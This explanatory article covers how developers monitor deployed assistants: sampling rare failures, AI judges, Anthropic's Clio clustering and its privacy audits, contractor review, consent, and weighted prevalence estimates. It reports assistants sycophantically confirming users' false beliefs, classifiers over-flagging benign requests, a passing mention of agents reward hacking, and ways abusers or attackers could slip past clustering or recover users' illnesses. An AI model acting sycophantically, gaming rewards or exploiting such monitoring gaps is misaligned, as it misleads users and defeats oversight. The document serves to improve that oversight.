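# How people and AI systems together inspect a model's behaviour across many users and over time

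## What the oversight system has to do

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs, trained on very large amounts of text, that answer people in ordinary language. Once a company releases one, it holds far more conversations than the company's staff could read. Oversight means inspecting what the model does in those conversations, judging it, and changing the model or its use as a result. Developers and outside researchers now use other AI systems to do much of the reading, while people check part of it and decide what to do.

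*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when its behaviour creates a risk. It distinguishes real-time from systemic oversight. In real-time oversight, someone stops or corrects a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist fixes an AI-written report. In systemic oversight, developers watch aggregate data over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. Oversight of a mass-market assistant is mostly systemic, because a conversation has usually ended by the time anyone looks at it.

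### Why reading single answers is not enough

Suppose an assistant has 1 million conversations a week, and in 1 of every 1,000 it confirms a user's false belief. For example, a user mentions that antibiotics cure flu, and the assistant agrees and builds on it. That makes 1,000 bad conversations a week. Reading all 1 million at three minutes each would take 50,000 hours, which is a week of full-time work for 1,250 people.

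If 1 in 1,000 conversations is bad, someone who reads 100 picked at random has a 90% chance of seeing no bad ones (0.999 multiplied by itself 100 times). The chance is still 37% after 1,000 conversations, and falls to 5% after about 3,000. Finding one bad conversation shows that the behaviour exists, but it is little help in judging whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

The rate is invented but realistic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week of December 2025. They found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of them, about 1 in 1,300. The term covers conversations in which the assistant confirms a delusional belief or supplies fabricated information, and it indicates only a risk that the user comes away misled. Small tests before release, like a casual reader, miss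 behaviour this rare because they cover too few conversations. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can respond safely throughout a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

An average over all users can also hide which users the failures affect. Suppose that all 1,000 bad conversations came from speakers of one language who make up 2% of the traffic. The overall rate would still be 0.1%, but the rate for those users would be 5%. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) looked for this kind of gap. They had a model translate Chinese users' real requests into English at controlled levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the resulting prompts to 34 models. Less fluent prompts got worse answers. Each additional point on a four-point fluency scale raised answer quality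 by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five, depending on the aspect of fluency. These effects are small, and the study used machine-translated English rather than the English of real learners and had another model score the answers. Nobody would spot such a small deficit in a single answer, so finding it requires comparing groups.

Topic matters as much as language. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for some form of distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% in software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of use. That much programming lowers the overall average and makes it look reassuring.

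Other failures cannot be seen in any single conversation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to affirm its users whether or not they deserve it. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic AI reported lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one, 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The researchers found this modest effect through surveys. A system that reads transcripts one at a time would have missed it, as would the analysis by Sharma and colleagues, which privacy restrictions limited to single conversations.

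In *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, Skumanich and Kim (2026) argue, without data of their own, that some risks show only in aggregate. Their example is a writing assistant whose output suits each team in an organisation but repeats the same narrative structure across teams.

### Feedback, judges and reviewers

An assistant may confirm a false belief partly because of how developers train it. They first train a model on a large body of text. Then they collect human feedback by showing people two answers to the same request and asking which one they prefer. They use many such choices to train a second model, the preference model, to predict which answer people would pick. Its score serves as a reward in further training, which makes the first model more likely to give high-scoring answers. Developers now add other material, such as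 synthetic examples that they generate from written principles, but Sharma and colleagues describe human feedback as still central.

People tend to like agreement. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled AI systems, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, more often because it understood them than because its advice was good. Sharma and colleagues also found that Claude conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential received thumbs-up ratings more often than the baseline. Training that rewards what people like in the moment can therefore reward the behaviour that oversight is meant to detect.

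An AI judge is a model that reads a conversation alongside a rubric, the written definition of the behaviour, and returns a label or a score. AI judges are attractive because they are fast. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) draws on collections of model outputs labelled by experts. Each collection took substantial effort to label but covers only a few thousand outputs, which a deployed system can produce in seconds. However, the information a judge has depends on who built the check. If neither its instructions nor its training supplied the relevant fact, the judge cannot tell whether a belief the assistant confirmed is true.

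Judges are also less reliable for some users than for others, and these can be the same users whom the model may serve worst. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how seven models answer users' false statements in five languages, compared an AI judge's labels with those of native speakers. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In English, the judge's agreement with the speakers was 0.78, close to the 0.82 between the two speakers themselves. In Yoruba, it was 0.67, compared with 0.89 between the two speakers.

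Human reviewers differ in what they know. Crowd workers, members of the public whom researchers hire through online platforms, are available in large numbers but may have no special skill at the task. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recruited 475 crowd workers to check the accuracy of AI-written sentences. They came from a pool screened for general competence but not for fact-checking ability.

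Experts have that knowledge but cost more, and they do not always agree either. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to people in serious distress and agreed in 71–77% of cases. Users know what they meant and what happened afterwards, which no outside reviewer does. But the user in the running example is badly placed to judge, because someone who holds a false belief has no reason to mark down an answer that confirms it.

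"Scalable oversight", a common name for this field, has two meanings. One is covering more outputs, such as a million conversations when people can read only a few hundred. The other is judging harder outputs, such as a claim about a drug interaction that a crowd worker could not check unaided. Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight" for this second task because the older term may also refer to volume. Progress on one task need not help with the other, since a judge inexpensive enough to label every conversation can still be wrong about the drug interaction.

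The methods behind this kind of oversight system were developed over about eight years. Jain and colleagues trace the idea of using AI to help people evaluate AI to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, and training on human feedback to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. AI critics, which are models that point out flaws for a human reviewer, came later and include CriticGPT, from 2024. That same year, Tamkin and colleagues presented Clio, a privacy-preserving tool for analysing users' real conversations with a released model.

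### The cycle, step by step

The oversight system has to define the behaviour, collect conversations, have AI read them and have people judge some of them. It then has to estimate how often the behaviour occurs, compare that rate over time, change the model and check the effect of the change. OpenAI describes much the same loop in five steps. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers most of the loop for one real case, from a sample of 1 million conversations to a retrained model.

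People have to define what counts as the behaviour being measured, and ambiguous responses make this hard. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, users asserted something false while asking for study material or academic papers. The models pushed back in 65.3% of their responses, but 29.4% of all responses mixed pushback with affirmation, usually with the affirmation first. A test with 300 crowd workers suggested that such mixed answers may leave the misconception in place. The rubric has to specify whether an answer that calls a false claim "insightful" and then hints at a problem counts as confirming the claim, and the measured rate depends on that decision. Sharma and colleagues used four grades, ranging from none to severe. Leaving a minor error uncorrected was mild, and endorsing a delusion was severe. AI helps here mainly by applying a draft of the rubric, which exposes the cases that its wording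 leaves open.

People decide which conversations the sample should represent, and software sorts them. Anthropic's team drew 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. An AI classifier then picked out roughly 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their personal life.

AI does nearly all the reading, often in two passes to save money. Sharma and colleagues had a small model discard irrelevant conversations before a stronger model graded the rest. The small model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, so at least one in ten never reached the stronger model. The stronger model's grade was within one grade of the human label more than 95% of the time. This figure is less reassuring for counts of severe cases, because on a four-grade scale a model can confuse moderate with severe and still be within one grade.

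People then judge part of what the AI has read. *RAGAL* (2026), an account of a technical-support assistant at a government agency, shows how useful a small check can be. The first rubric told an AI judge to compare the assistant's answer with what a human operator had done. The assistant could only propose fixes, not carry them out, so the judge repeatedly marked it down and reported a 60% rate of hallucination, or made-up content. A person found the mistake by auditing 20 verdicts. Privacy makes such audits harder with consumer conversations. Anthropic's researchers checked a small subset by hand, and only where users had given permission.

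The system next has to produce rates, which are hard to interpret without knowing the denominator. Anthropic reported sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations, which made up about 6% of the sample, so the rate was roughly 0.5% of all conversations. OpenAI reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. AI supplies the counts, while people choose the denominator and work out how much the judge's errors have distorted the rate.

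People have to do more when comparing behaviour over time. Models can apply the same rubric to old and new conversations, as they did in Sharma and colleagues' study of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Distortion potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The rise coincided with new model releases but was too gradual for a release alone to explain it, and the mix of users who left ratings may also have changed. Sharma and colleagues could not determine the cause.

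To change the model, a team first has to choose a target. Spirituality had the highest sycophancy rate in Anthropic's data, at 38%, but relationships, at 25%, had more sycophantic conversations in total, so the team worked on relationships. It found that Claude became sycophantic more often when users pushed back, and built synthetic scenarios based on the ways users did this. Claude produced two answers to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour.

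To check the change, the team gave the new models the opening parts of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 showed half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. Much else had changed between the two models, and Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the drop. Claude models also did the grading in both the original survey and the training, so a blind spot they share could affect both stages, and only the small human sample could reveal it.

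A check can also be a forecast. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes replaying past conversations with a candidate model, stating the expected rate of misbehaviour, and comparing it with the rate users encounter after release. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that direct evaluation of this kind has limited statistical resolution for very rare behaviour.

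### The questions for the running example

The developer of the invented assistant does not know that the rate is 1 in 1,000, and has to find out without letting staff browse private conversations. It needs to work out how many conversations the AI judge must read, how many of the 1,000 bad ones the judge flags, and how many of the 999,000 clean ones it flags by mistake. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Somebody must then decide which flags a person should review, whether that person needs to be an expert, and whose verdict stands when reviewers disagree.

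Suppose that a month later the estimate is 1,300 a week. The model may have got worse, users may have started asking about different things, or someone may have reworded the rubric. If the developer then retrains the model and the estimate drops to 500, the developer still has to find out whether the retraining caused the drop, and whether the model has begun to contradict users who were right. The system also needs a way to detect whether the judge has been missing a large share of the bad conversations, such as half of them, all along.

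## Having AI read conversations while protecting their users

The developer of the invented assistant can use an AI system to search the assistant's million weekly conversations in two ways. It can have the AI answer the same question about every conversation, such as whether the assistant confirmed something false, and count the answers. It can also have the AI describe each conversation in a sentence or two and group similar descriptions, so that a person can look through the groups for problems. Anthropic calls grouping "bottom-up" because, unlike most safety tests, it does not require knowing in advance what to look for.

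### Fixed questions and open-ended grouping

If an AI answers a fixed question about every conversation by choosing from the same short list, the developer can calculate the share of conversations that get each answer, compare some answers with people's own labels, and repeat the measurement next month. Sharma and colleagues graded conversations for distortion potential in this way. But this method only detects what the question covers. A developer who asks about false beliefs will not learn that the assistant has also started telling users to skip medical appointments.

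Grouping conversations can reveal problems that nobody had listed in advance. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built for this purpose and now calls Anthropic Insights. The tool found a large group of conversations in which users of many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so checking each one separately would have missed the problem. Staff examined the accounts together, concluded that someone was coordinating them, and removed them.

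Grouping conversations by topic tends to miss failures that are rare and scattered. Suppose the developer sorts its million conversations into 10,000 groups of about 100. The 1,000 bad conversations concern flu, tax law, history and many other topics, so each joins a group in which the assistant mostly did well. About one group in ten would contain a bad conversation, and the group's name would describe the other 99. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their tool is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

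The developer could instead group conversations by what the assistant did wrong, but then the wording of the question matters. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will answer a question about every conversation, even when it offers no basis for an answer. Asked about users' attitudes to running, Claude might decide that someone who wanted book recommendations prefers sedentary activities. Asked to criticise a conversation in which the assistant behaved well, it will find something to criticise. Anthropic's remedy is to allow the answer "nothing notable", or to select suspect conversations with a separate classifier (a model that sorts items into set categories) before grouping them.

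The size of a group also doesn't give a reliable rate. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and a slight change in how Claude words its descriptions can split one behaviour across several groups. Each conversation also goes into only one group, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer service, cover several topics. The company therefore recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and groups for learning what each category contains. In the running example, groups would be used to discover the kinds of false belief that users bring, then a fixed question would be written to count them.

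### How Clio works

Clio starts from a random sample, and how the analyst draws it affects the result. Sampling the assistant's answers and then taking the conversation around each one favours long conversations. A developer that wants a rate per conversation needs to sample the conversations themselves, so that long and short ones have an equal chance of being picked. A small model can also screen the sample with a yes-or-no question. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used such a screen to keep only conversations related to politics or voting, and then grouped those.

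Next, a model reads each conversation and answers several questions about it, such as what the user wanted, which languages appear, and how concerning the conversation is on a scale of 1 to 5. Each answer is called a "facet". Ordinary code supplies other facets, like the number of messages. Tamkin and colleagues instruct the model to write at most two sentences for each open-ended facet, without names, places, contact details or any other proper nouns. Because this step runs once per conversation, they used a small, inexpensive model, Claude 3 Haiku. The step still accounted for $45 of the estimated $48.81 cost of processing 100,000 conversations. At those 2024 prices, processing the invented assistant's million weekly conversations would cost about $490.

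Another model converts each description into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then groups the embeddings into clusters. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, which can run to many thousands, and the algorithm places that many centre points among the embeddings. It assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. Anthropic keeps its settings secret because anyone who knew them could work out how much coordinated abuse could pass without forming its own cluster.

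To name a cluster, a stronger model reads 50 random descriptions from the cluster and the 50 nearest descriptions outside it. It then writes a two-sentence summary and a name of up to ten words that fits the first set but not the second.

Thousands of cluster names are still too many to browse, so Clio builds a hierarchy. It embeds the clusters' names and summaries and uses them to group the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges duplicates, assigns every cluster to the best-fitting category, and renames each category to fit the clusters assigned to it. Clio repeats this process until a few dozen categories remain at the top. An analyst can then move down from "writing" to a particular kind of writing, or colour a map of the clusters by language or level of concern.

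One conversation from WildChat, a public collection of chats, shows how much detail is lost between a conversation and the names of its clusters. A user asked why their crew in the video game Jailbreak would want to play ranked matches while the top crews were online, and told the assistant not to talk about improving their skills. The description kept most of this, even the name of the game, despite the instruction to omit proper nouns. The lowest cluster was named "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings", and the highest "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment". Nobody could identify the user from either name. But because the description recorded only what the user wanted, nobody could tell whether the assistant had answered the question well.

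### Testing Clio's accuracy

Clio can go wrong at each step, so Tamkin and colleagues had people check the steps separately. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with their descriptions and judged 96% of the descriptions accurate. The inaccurate ones usually left out some of the topics in a long conversation. Reviewers also checked 5,904 conversations that Clio had assigned to clusters and found that about 3% did not clearly belong.

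The researchers then ran the whole process on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94% of them in the correct one of 20 broad categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy stayed above 92% in all 15 languages, but fell to 84% on a comparable set about harmful topics. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that Claude's reluctance to discuss such topics affected both how it wrote the synthetic conversations and how it analysed them. Some of the harmful categories also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices.

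These results are weaker evidence than they seem that Clio can discover new problems. The researchers gave Clio the correct list of broad categories and had it sort its clusters into them, so the 94% measures how well it preserves known topics. When Clio had to invent its own categories, the researchers judged the results by eye. Most looked sensible, though many questions about geopolitics ended up in a category that also covered technical troubleshooting.

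The figures also apply only to topics, such as "the user asked about flu". Anthropic now cautions that the original tests did not cover facets in which Claude judges the user's emotions or the assistant's behaviour, such as "the assistant confirmed a false belief about flu". It says nobody should cite the published accuracy in support of those facets.

Anthropic also knows that Clio's cluster names tend to overstate harm. Clio's instructions tell Claude to slightly prefer names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to name a problem when asked about harms. A conversation in which an assistant merely agreed with someone can end up in a cluster labelled "uncritical sycophancy". A safety team looking for leads may accept some false alarms in order to miss fewer problems, but a developer that treated the size of such a cluster as its error rate would probably overstate the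 problem.

### Testing Clio's privacy

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. First, the model that describes each conversation is told to leave out private information. Second, Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The account minimum is needed because one person who discussed their own lawsuit 500 times could otherwise fill a cluster alone. Third, the model that names clusters is also told to leave out private information. Fourth, a final model audits the results and removes any cluster that still contains private information. The raw conversations stay in a restricted environment that only a small number of staff can enter.

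Tamkin and colleagues measured the effect on 5,000 real conversations, using a scale from 1 (the text could identify an individual) to 5 (it contains nothing identifying). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, the two unacceptable grades. After the first layer, this fell to about 1.5%. No cluster summary scored 3 or lower. An AI auditor did the scoring, and in a separate test it classified 98% of 1,237 examples correctly. The researchers made the private examples by adding fictional personal details to harmless summaries, so the test covers only the kinds of leak they thought of.

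A system with weaker privacy layers can leak badly. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations, then checked whether they reappeared in summaries of clusters. When the summaries quoted example conversations, which Clio's do not, they exposed planted strings in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster and adding automatic redaction reduced the leaks to zero, but this result overstates the protection because the redaction rules included patterns written to match the planted strings. The drop in published clusters from 54 to 32, a loss of 41%, is more informative. Small clusters are the most likely to expose someone, but an unusual failure of the assistant would also stand out in them.

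Clio's privacy layers have not stopped every attack. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested an attack on a local copy of Clio, using synthetic medical conversations. Starting from a user's age, gender and one symptom, the attack recovered the user's illness in up to 65% of cases, and the AI auditor flagged none of the leaks. The 65% figure came from a copy running Qwen, a family of open models. With Claude models and 100,000 conversations, a size closer to Clio's normal use, the attack recovered the illness in 2% of cases, even when it started with more symptoms. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was considering improvements such as better filtering and tighter access.

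Anthropic has since commissioned an audit from a team at Imperial College London, which had two weeks to examine the cluster summaries that Anthropic planned to publish from three outside research projects. Anthropic reports that the team could not identify any user, although it linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project. As a result, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially. Annamalai and colleagues are not reassured, because the audit assumed a less capable attacker than theirs. Anthropic considers their kind of attack possible but too difficult to be worth the reward. An audit of published summaries cannot settle this disagreement about which attackers to plan for.

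A more rigorous alternative is differential privacy, which adds calculated randomness so that the published result barely depends on any one person's conversation. Annamalai and colleagues found that a system of this kind resisted their attack much better, even at a weak privacy setting. However, it produces less useful summaries. Tamkin and colleagues had decided against formal guarantees because these are hard to apply to written descriptions, which carry much more detail than counts.

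### Finding the mistakes of safety classifiers

Anthropic also runs safety classifiers, models that flag conversations which may break its usage rules. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for the classifiers' mistakes. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was in a sample of 500,000, and the researchers compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two generally rose together, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match. The clusters where they diverged were of most interest because they could point to classifier mistakes.

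The classifiers flagged too much in clusters about job applications, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details and the rules prohibit tracking people. They also flagged harmless programming questions that touched on security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They flagged too little in other clusters, and often missed requests to translate sexually explicit text. They caught 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

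One flagged conversation about a paladin's sword would look like chance, but a cluster of them points to a fault that engineers can fix. The method treats Claude's rating as the correct answer, however. Claude ranked 200 conversations much as people did, with a correlation of 0.84, but if Claude and the classifiers overlook the same kind of harm, both scores will be low and the cluster will look fine. The 31% also doesn't mean that the classifiers missed 69% of violations, because some conversations in the cluster may not have broken a rule.

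Clio protects privacy less when Anthropic uses it to look for abuse. Anthropic drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts and read flagged conversations. Anthropic does not automatically ban anyone based on a cluster alone. Its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* tells users that staff have no access to raw conversations in research runs, but that safety runs can lead back to an account.

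### Refining the question while reading

Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, is built on the opposite assumption, that a person should read examples before settling on a question. It works on transcripts of AI agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. A single collection can contain 400 million tokens (words or pieces of words), so an AI assistant does the first reading.

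The person starts with a vague concern, for instance that an agent is "reward hacking", or exploiting how the scoring works to get a high score. The assistant looks through the transcripts, shows the person passages that might count, and asks what they had in mind. Their answers make the rubric more precise. After several rounds, the person should have a precise question and an answer backed by passages they can read for themselves.

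The developer of the invented assistant might start by describing the behaviour as "it agrees with things that are false". The first passages could include a short story, written at the user's request, in which antibiotics cure flu. A second passage might answer a question about antibiotic doses without mentioning that the drugs do not work on flu. In a third, the assistant might call the belief understandable and then correct it. The developer would probably exclude the story, include the answer about doses, and have to think about the third. The original description did not settle any of these cases, and the developer would not have learned from a list of cluster names that it needed to.

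Docent therefore ends with a fixed question that a person has tried out on real material. The person still depends on the passages the assistant retrieves. If the assistant never retrieves a conversation in Yoruba, the rubric is developed without one, and the count may be wrong for Yoruba speakers. Transluce proposes to judge tools of this kind by whether people who have used them can correctly answer probing questions about the model under study. This standard is demanding because a fluent explanation can leave someone confident but wrong.

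Docent can work this way because its users are allowed to read the transcripts. Consumer conversations often contain private information, while an agent's test runs usually don't. Clio can also open example conversations behind a cluster, but Anthropic restricts this function to public or synthetic data and to staff with an authorised need.

### People reading conversations directly

Some developers do have people read real conversations on a large scale. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read what people write to ChatGPT, sometimes including whole conversations. The contractors rate and critique ChatGPT's replies. His September report was based on internal OpenAI documents and real prompts that the news site 404 Media had obtained. According to the documents, part of the aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and to stop it from presenting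 itself as human.

A contractor who reads a whole conversation can notice things that a two-sentence description would lose, such as a correction ten messages later. But the contractors' main task is to improve ChatGPT's answers, and they could not read all its conversations. At three minutes per conversation, 500 full-time contractors could read 400,000 a week, and ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. Someone has to choose which conversations the contractors see, and that choice limits what their ratings can show about the conversations they don't see.

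The contractors do not see usernames, but they do see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, according to Constantin (2026) in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where in the world they may live. This background helps a reviewer judge whether an answer suited the person, but it also makes the person easier to recognise.

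OpenAI says that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information before the contractors see anything. It also warns that the filter can make mistakes, such as missing uncommon identifiers or removing too little when a text has little context. Some details can identify a person without looking like identifiers. Mehta gives the example of a software developer from a named city who announced a start-up on a particular date. A filter that looks for names and phone numbers would leave that description in, but a colleague would recognise the person at once.

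OpenAI acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can get through. When the site asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company did not answer, but it pointed to a help page after the article appeared. Someone who works with the prompts told the site they did not think users knew. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review for users who opt in, and said it removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats.

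### What a summary hides

Suppose an AI reader records that "the user asked about flu treatment and received accurate advice" when the assistant had endorsed antibiotics. The mistake goes into a cluster and then into a count. An analyst who sees only clusters can't notice it, because the privacy layers that protect the user's identity also hide the conversation that would reveal the mistake.

Anthropic explains in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind them. In one of the outside projects, Anthropic withheld all the results of one question because it strongly suspected that faulty wording had produced misleading clusters. By contrast, the person who found the faulty rubric in *RAGAL* could read the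 transcripts.

Analysts can test a question on conversations they are allowed to read. Anthropic's outside partners first tried their questions on WildChat, a public dataset, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's own traffic, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Testing on public data catches clumsy wording, but it cannot show how well a question will work on conversations unlike any in the public set.

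Another compromise is to let a few authorised people open only the conversations that an AI judge has flagged. This protects most users' privacy and lets reviewers find the judge's false alarms, but not the bad conversations it missed. If the judge in the running example misses half of the 1,000 bad conversations, those 500 are among roughly a million unflagged ones. A reviewer sampling unflagged conversations at random would have to read around 2,000 private exchanges, nearly all harmless, to find one miss. Checking for misses is therefore the most intrusive part of human review, and a developer worried about privacy will be tempted to skip it.

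Tamkin and colleagues also favour having AI do most of the reading because the work is repetitive and some conversations are distressing to read. But if no person ever reads the original text, only other models can check whether the models are right.

### Consent, default settings and the users who are missing

Developers ask for permission in different ways depending on who reads the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues rely on Anthropic's general privacy policy for aggregate analysis, since it allows the company to study anonymised patterns. Anthropic relies on a setting that each user controls for review by people. A user can therefore decline human review and still have their conversations included in the aggregate analysis.

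A company that removes names from its users' data may still have to tell them what it does with that data. Constantin points to a September 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, *EDPS v SRB*. The court held that the duty to inform people arises when an organisation collects their data, and depends on whether that organisation could identify them, even if the eventual recipient could not. On Constantin's reading, OpenAI owed its users an explanation whether or not a contractor could work out who wrote a prompt. Italy's data protection regulator had already fined OpenAI €15 million, €9 million of it for processing data without an adequate legal basis.

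Whether human review is on or off by default affects both the quality of consent and how well the sample represents users. If review is on by default, the sample will resemble the whole user base fairly closely, but many people in it may not know they agreed. Requiring users to turn it on means that participants have chosen to take part, but they may differ from everyone else. For one of the outside studies, of its programming tool Claude Code, Anthropic sampled only consumers who had opted in to letting the company use their data to improve its models. None of the three studies included business customers. Their results may still be sound, but they describe only the users who were eligible.

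The distortion can be large for a rare behaviour. Suppose that users responsible for 60% of the invented assistant's conversations allow human review, and that the assistant confirms a false belief in 0.05% of those conversations and 0.175% of the rest. That makes 300 bad conversations a week in the first group and 700 in the second, for a total of 1,000. A team that read only the permitted conversations and applied their rate to all conversations would report 500. Reading more of the permitted conversations would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

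In Sharma and colleagues' data, distortion potential was far more common in personal conversations than in programming ones. If people who discuss their marriages are less willing to share their conversations than people who discuss their code, a sample collected with permission will include too few of the conversations that go wrong most often, and will understate the problem. The sample could also overstate it, for instance if people who worry about privacy are harder to mislead.

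The developer can partly correct for differences between users who allow human review and users who decline it. Aggregate analysis can show how the two groups' topics differ, and the developer can give more weight to permitted conversations on topics that are underrepresented in the sample. This works only if the assistant treats both groups alike within a topic. The developer could also run its AI judge on both groups and compare the share of conversations it flags in each, without anyone reading the text. But people can check the judge's verdicts only for users who allowed review. If the judge makes more mistakes with users who declined, perhaps because they write about more private matters or in other languages, the comparison will be wrong, and checking the permitted conversations won't reveal the error.

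## Estimating how often a behaviour occurs

Even if every user of the invented assistant allowed human review, the developer would have to work from a sample, whose size would depend on what the developer wanted to learn. About 3,000 random conversations will very probably include a bad one, but measuring how often bad ones occur requires far more. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, explains how YouTube measures the share of videos that break its rules, and says that keeping the error to at most 20% requires roughly 100 bad cases. Reviewers would have to read about 100,000 conversations to find that many, which would take 5,000 hours at three minutes each.

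The shortage is worse for small groups of users. A language with 1% of the traffic accounts for only about 30 of 3,000 random conversations. Even if reviewers read all 10,000 conversations in that language from one week, they would find only about 10 bad ones at the average rate, so a precise estimate would require reading every conversation for ten weeks. Ruling out a large problem is more realistic. If reviewers read 3,000 conversations in that language and find nothing wrong, the rate there is probably below 1 in 1,000.

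### Sampling unevenly and weighting the results back

To get those 3,000, the developer can draw a fixed number of conversations from each language, which statisticians call stratified sampling. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 conversations in the small language and 3,000 in all the others, and find 15 bad ones in the first set (0.5%) and 3 in the second (0.1%). Pooling the two sets would give 18 in 6,000, or 0.3%, which is far too high because the small language makes up half the sample but only 1% of the traffic. The developer should multiply each group's rate by its share of the traffic and add the results, which gives 0.5% × 0.01 + 0.1% × 0.99 = 0.104%.

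The same method works for topics. Sharma and colleagues found far more distortion potential in conversations about relationships than in those about programming, so reviewers will find more bad cases per hour if they read more conversations about relationships. According to Liu, the sampling density should rise with the square root of the expected rate. If the assistant goes wrong 100 times as often on one topic as on another, the developer should sample the first topic 10 times as densely.

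Reviewers can also group conversations by a classifier's risk score instead of by topic. Suppose a classifier puts 50,000 of the million conversations in a high-risk group, and that group contains 800 of the 1,000 bad ones. If reviewers have time to read 10,000 conversations, under Liu's rule they would read about 3,100 from the high-risk group and 6,900 from the rest. They would find around 52 bad conversations, compared with 10 in a purely random sample. But the standard error, the typical gap between the estimate and the truth, would fall only from 32% of the rate to 20%. Only one or two of the 52 would come from the low-risk group, and each would add about 140 bad conversations to the estimated total, so the estimate would still depend heavily on whether reviewers happened to find none, one or three there.

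Pinterest runs a system of this kind every day to estimate what share of views on the site go to content that breaks a given rule (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Using risk scores to choose items raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the rule. The scores affect only which items the system picks, and the weights then correct for the uneven sampling. When the researchers made the scores worse in a simulation, the estimates stayed accurate but the confidence intervals widened by up to 63%. Favouring high-scoring items too strongly also widened the intervals. The most extreme setting produced an interval almost three times as wide as a moderate one, because a few items with very large weights dominated the result.

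If reviewers have never found a bad video in some range of scores, a sampling rule based on past results will stop drawing videos from that range, and people who want to evade detection may exploit the gap. Liu's remedy is to draw between 10% and 50% of the sample in the ordinary way, regardless of score. He also warns that if bad items take longer to confirm, a team that calculates the rate before all reviews are finished will understate it.

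Sampling users instead of conversations gives a different rate. If the developer picks users at random and then one conversation from each, someone who used the assistant once counts as much as someone who used it 200 times. This method suits questions about how many people have a bad experience. To recover the rate per conversation, the developer must weight each result by the number of conversations that user had.

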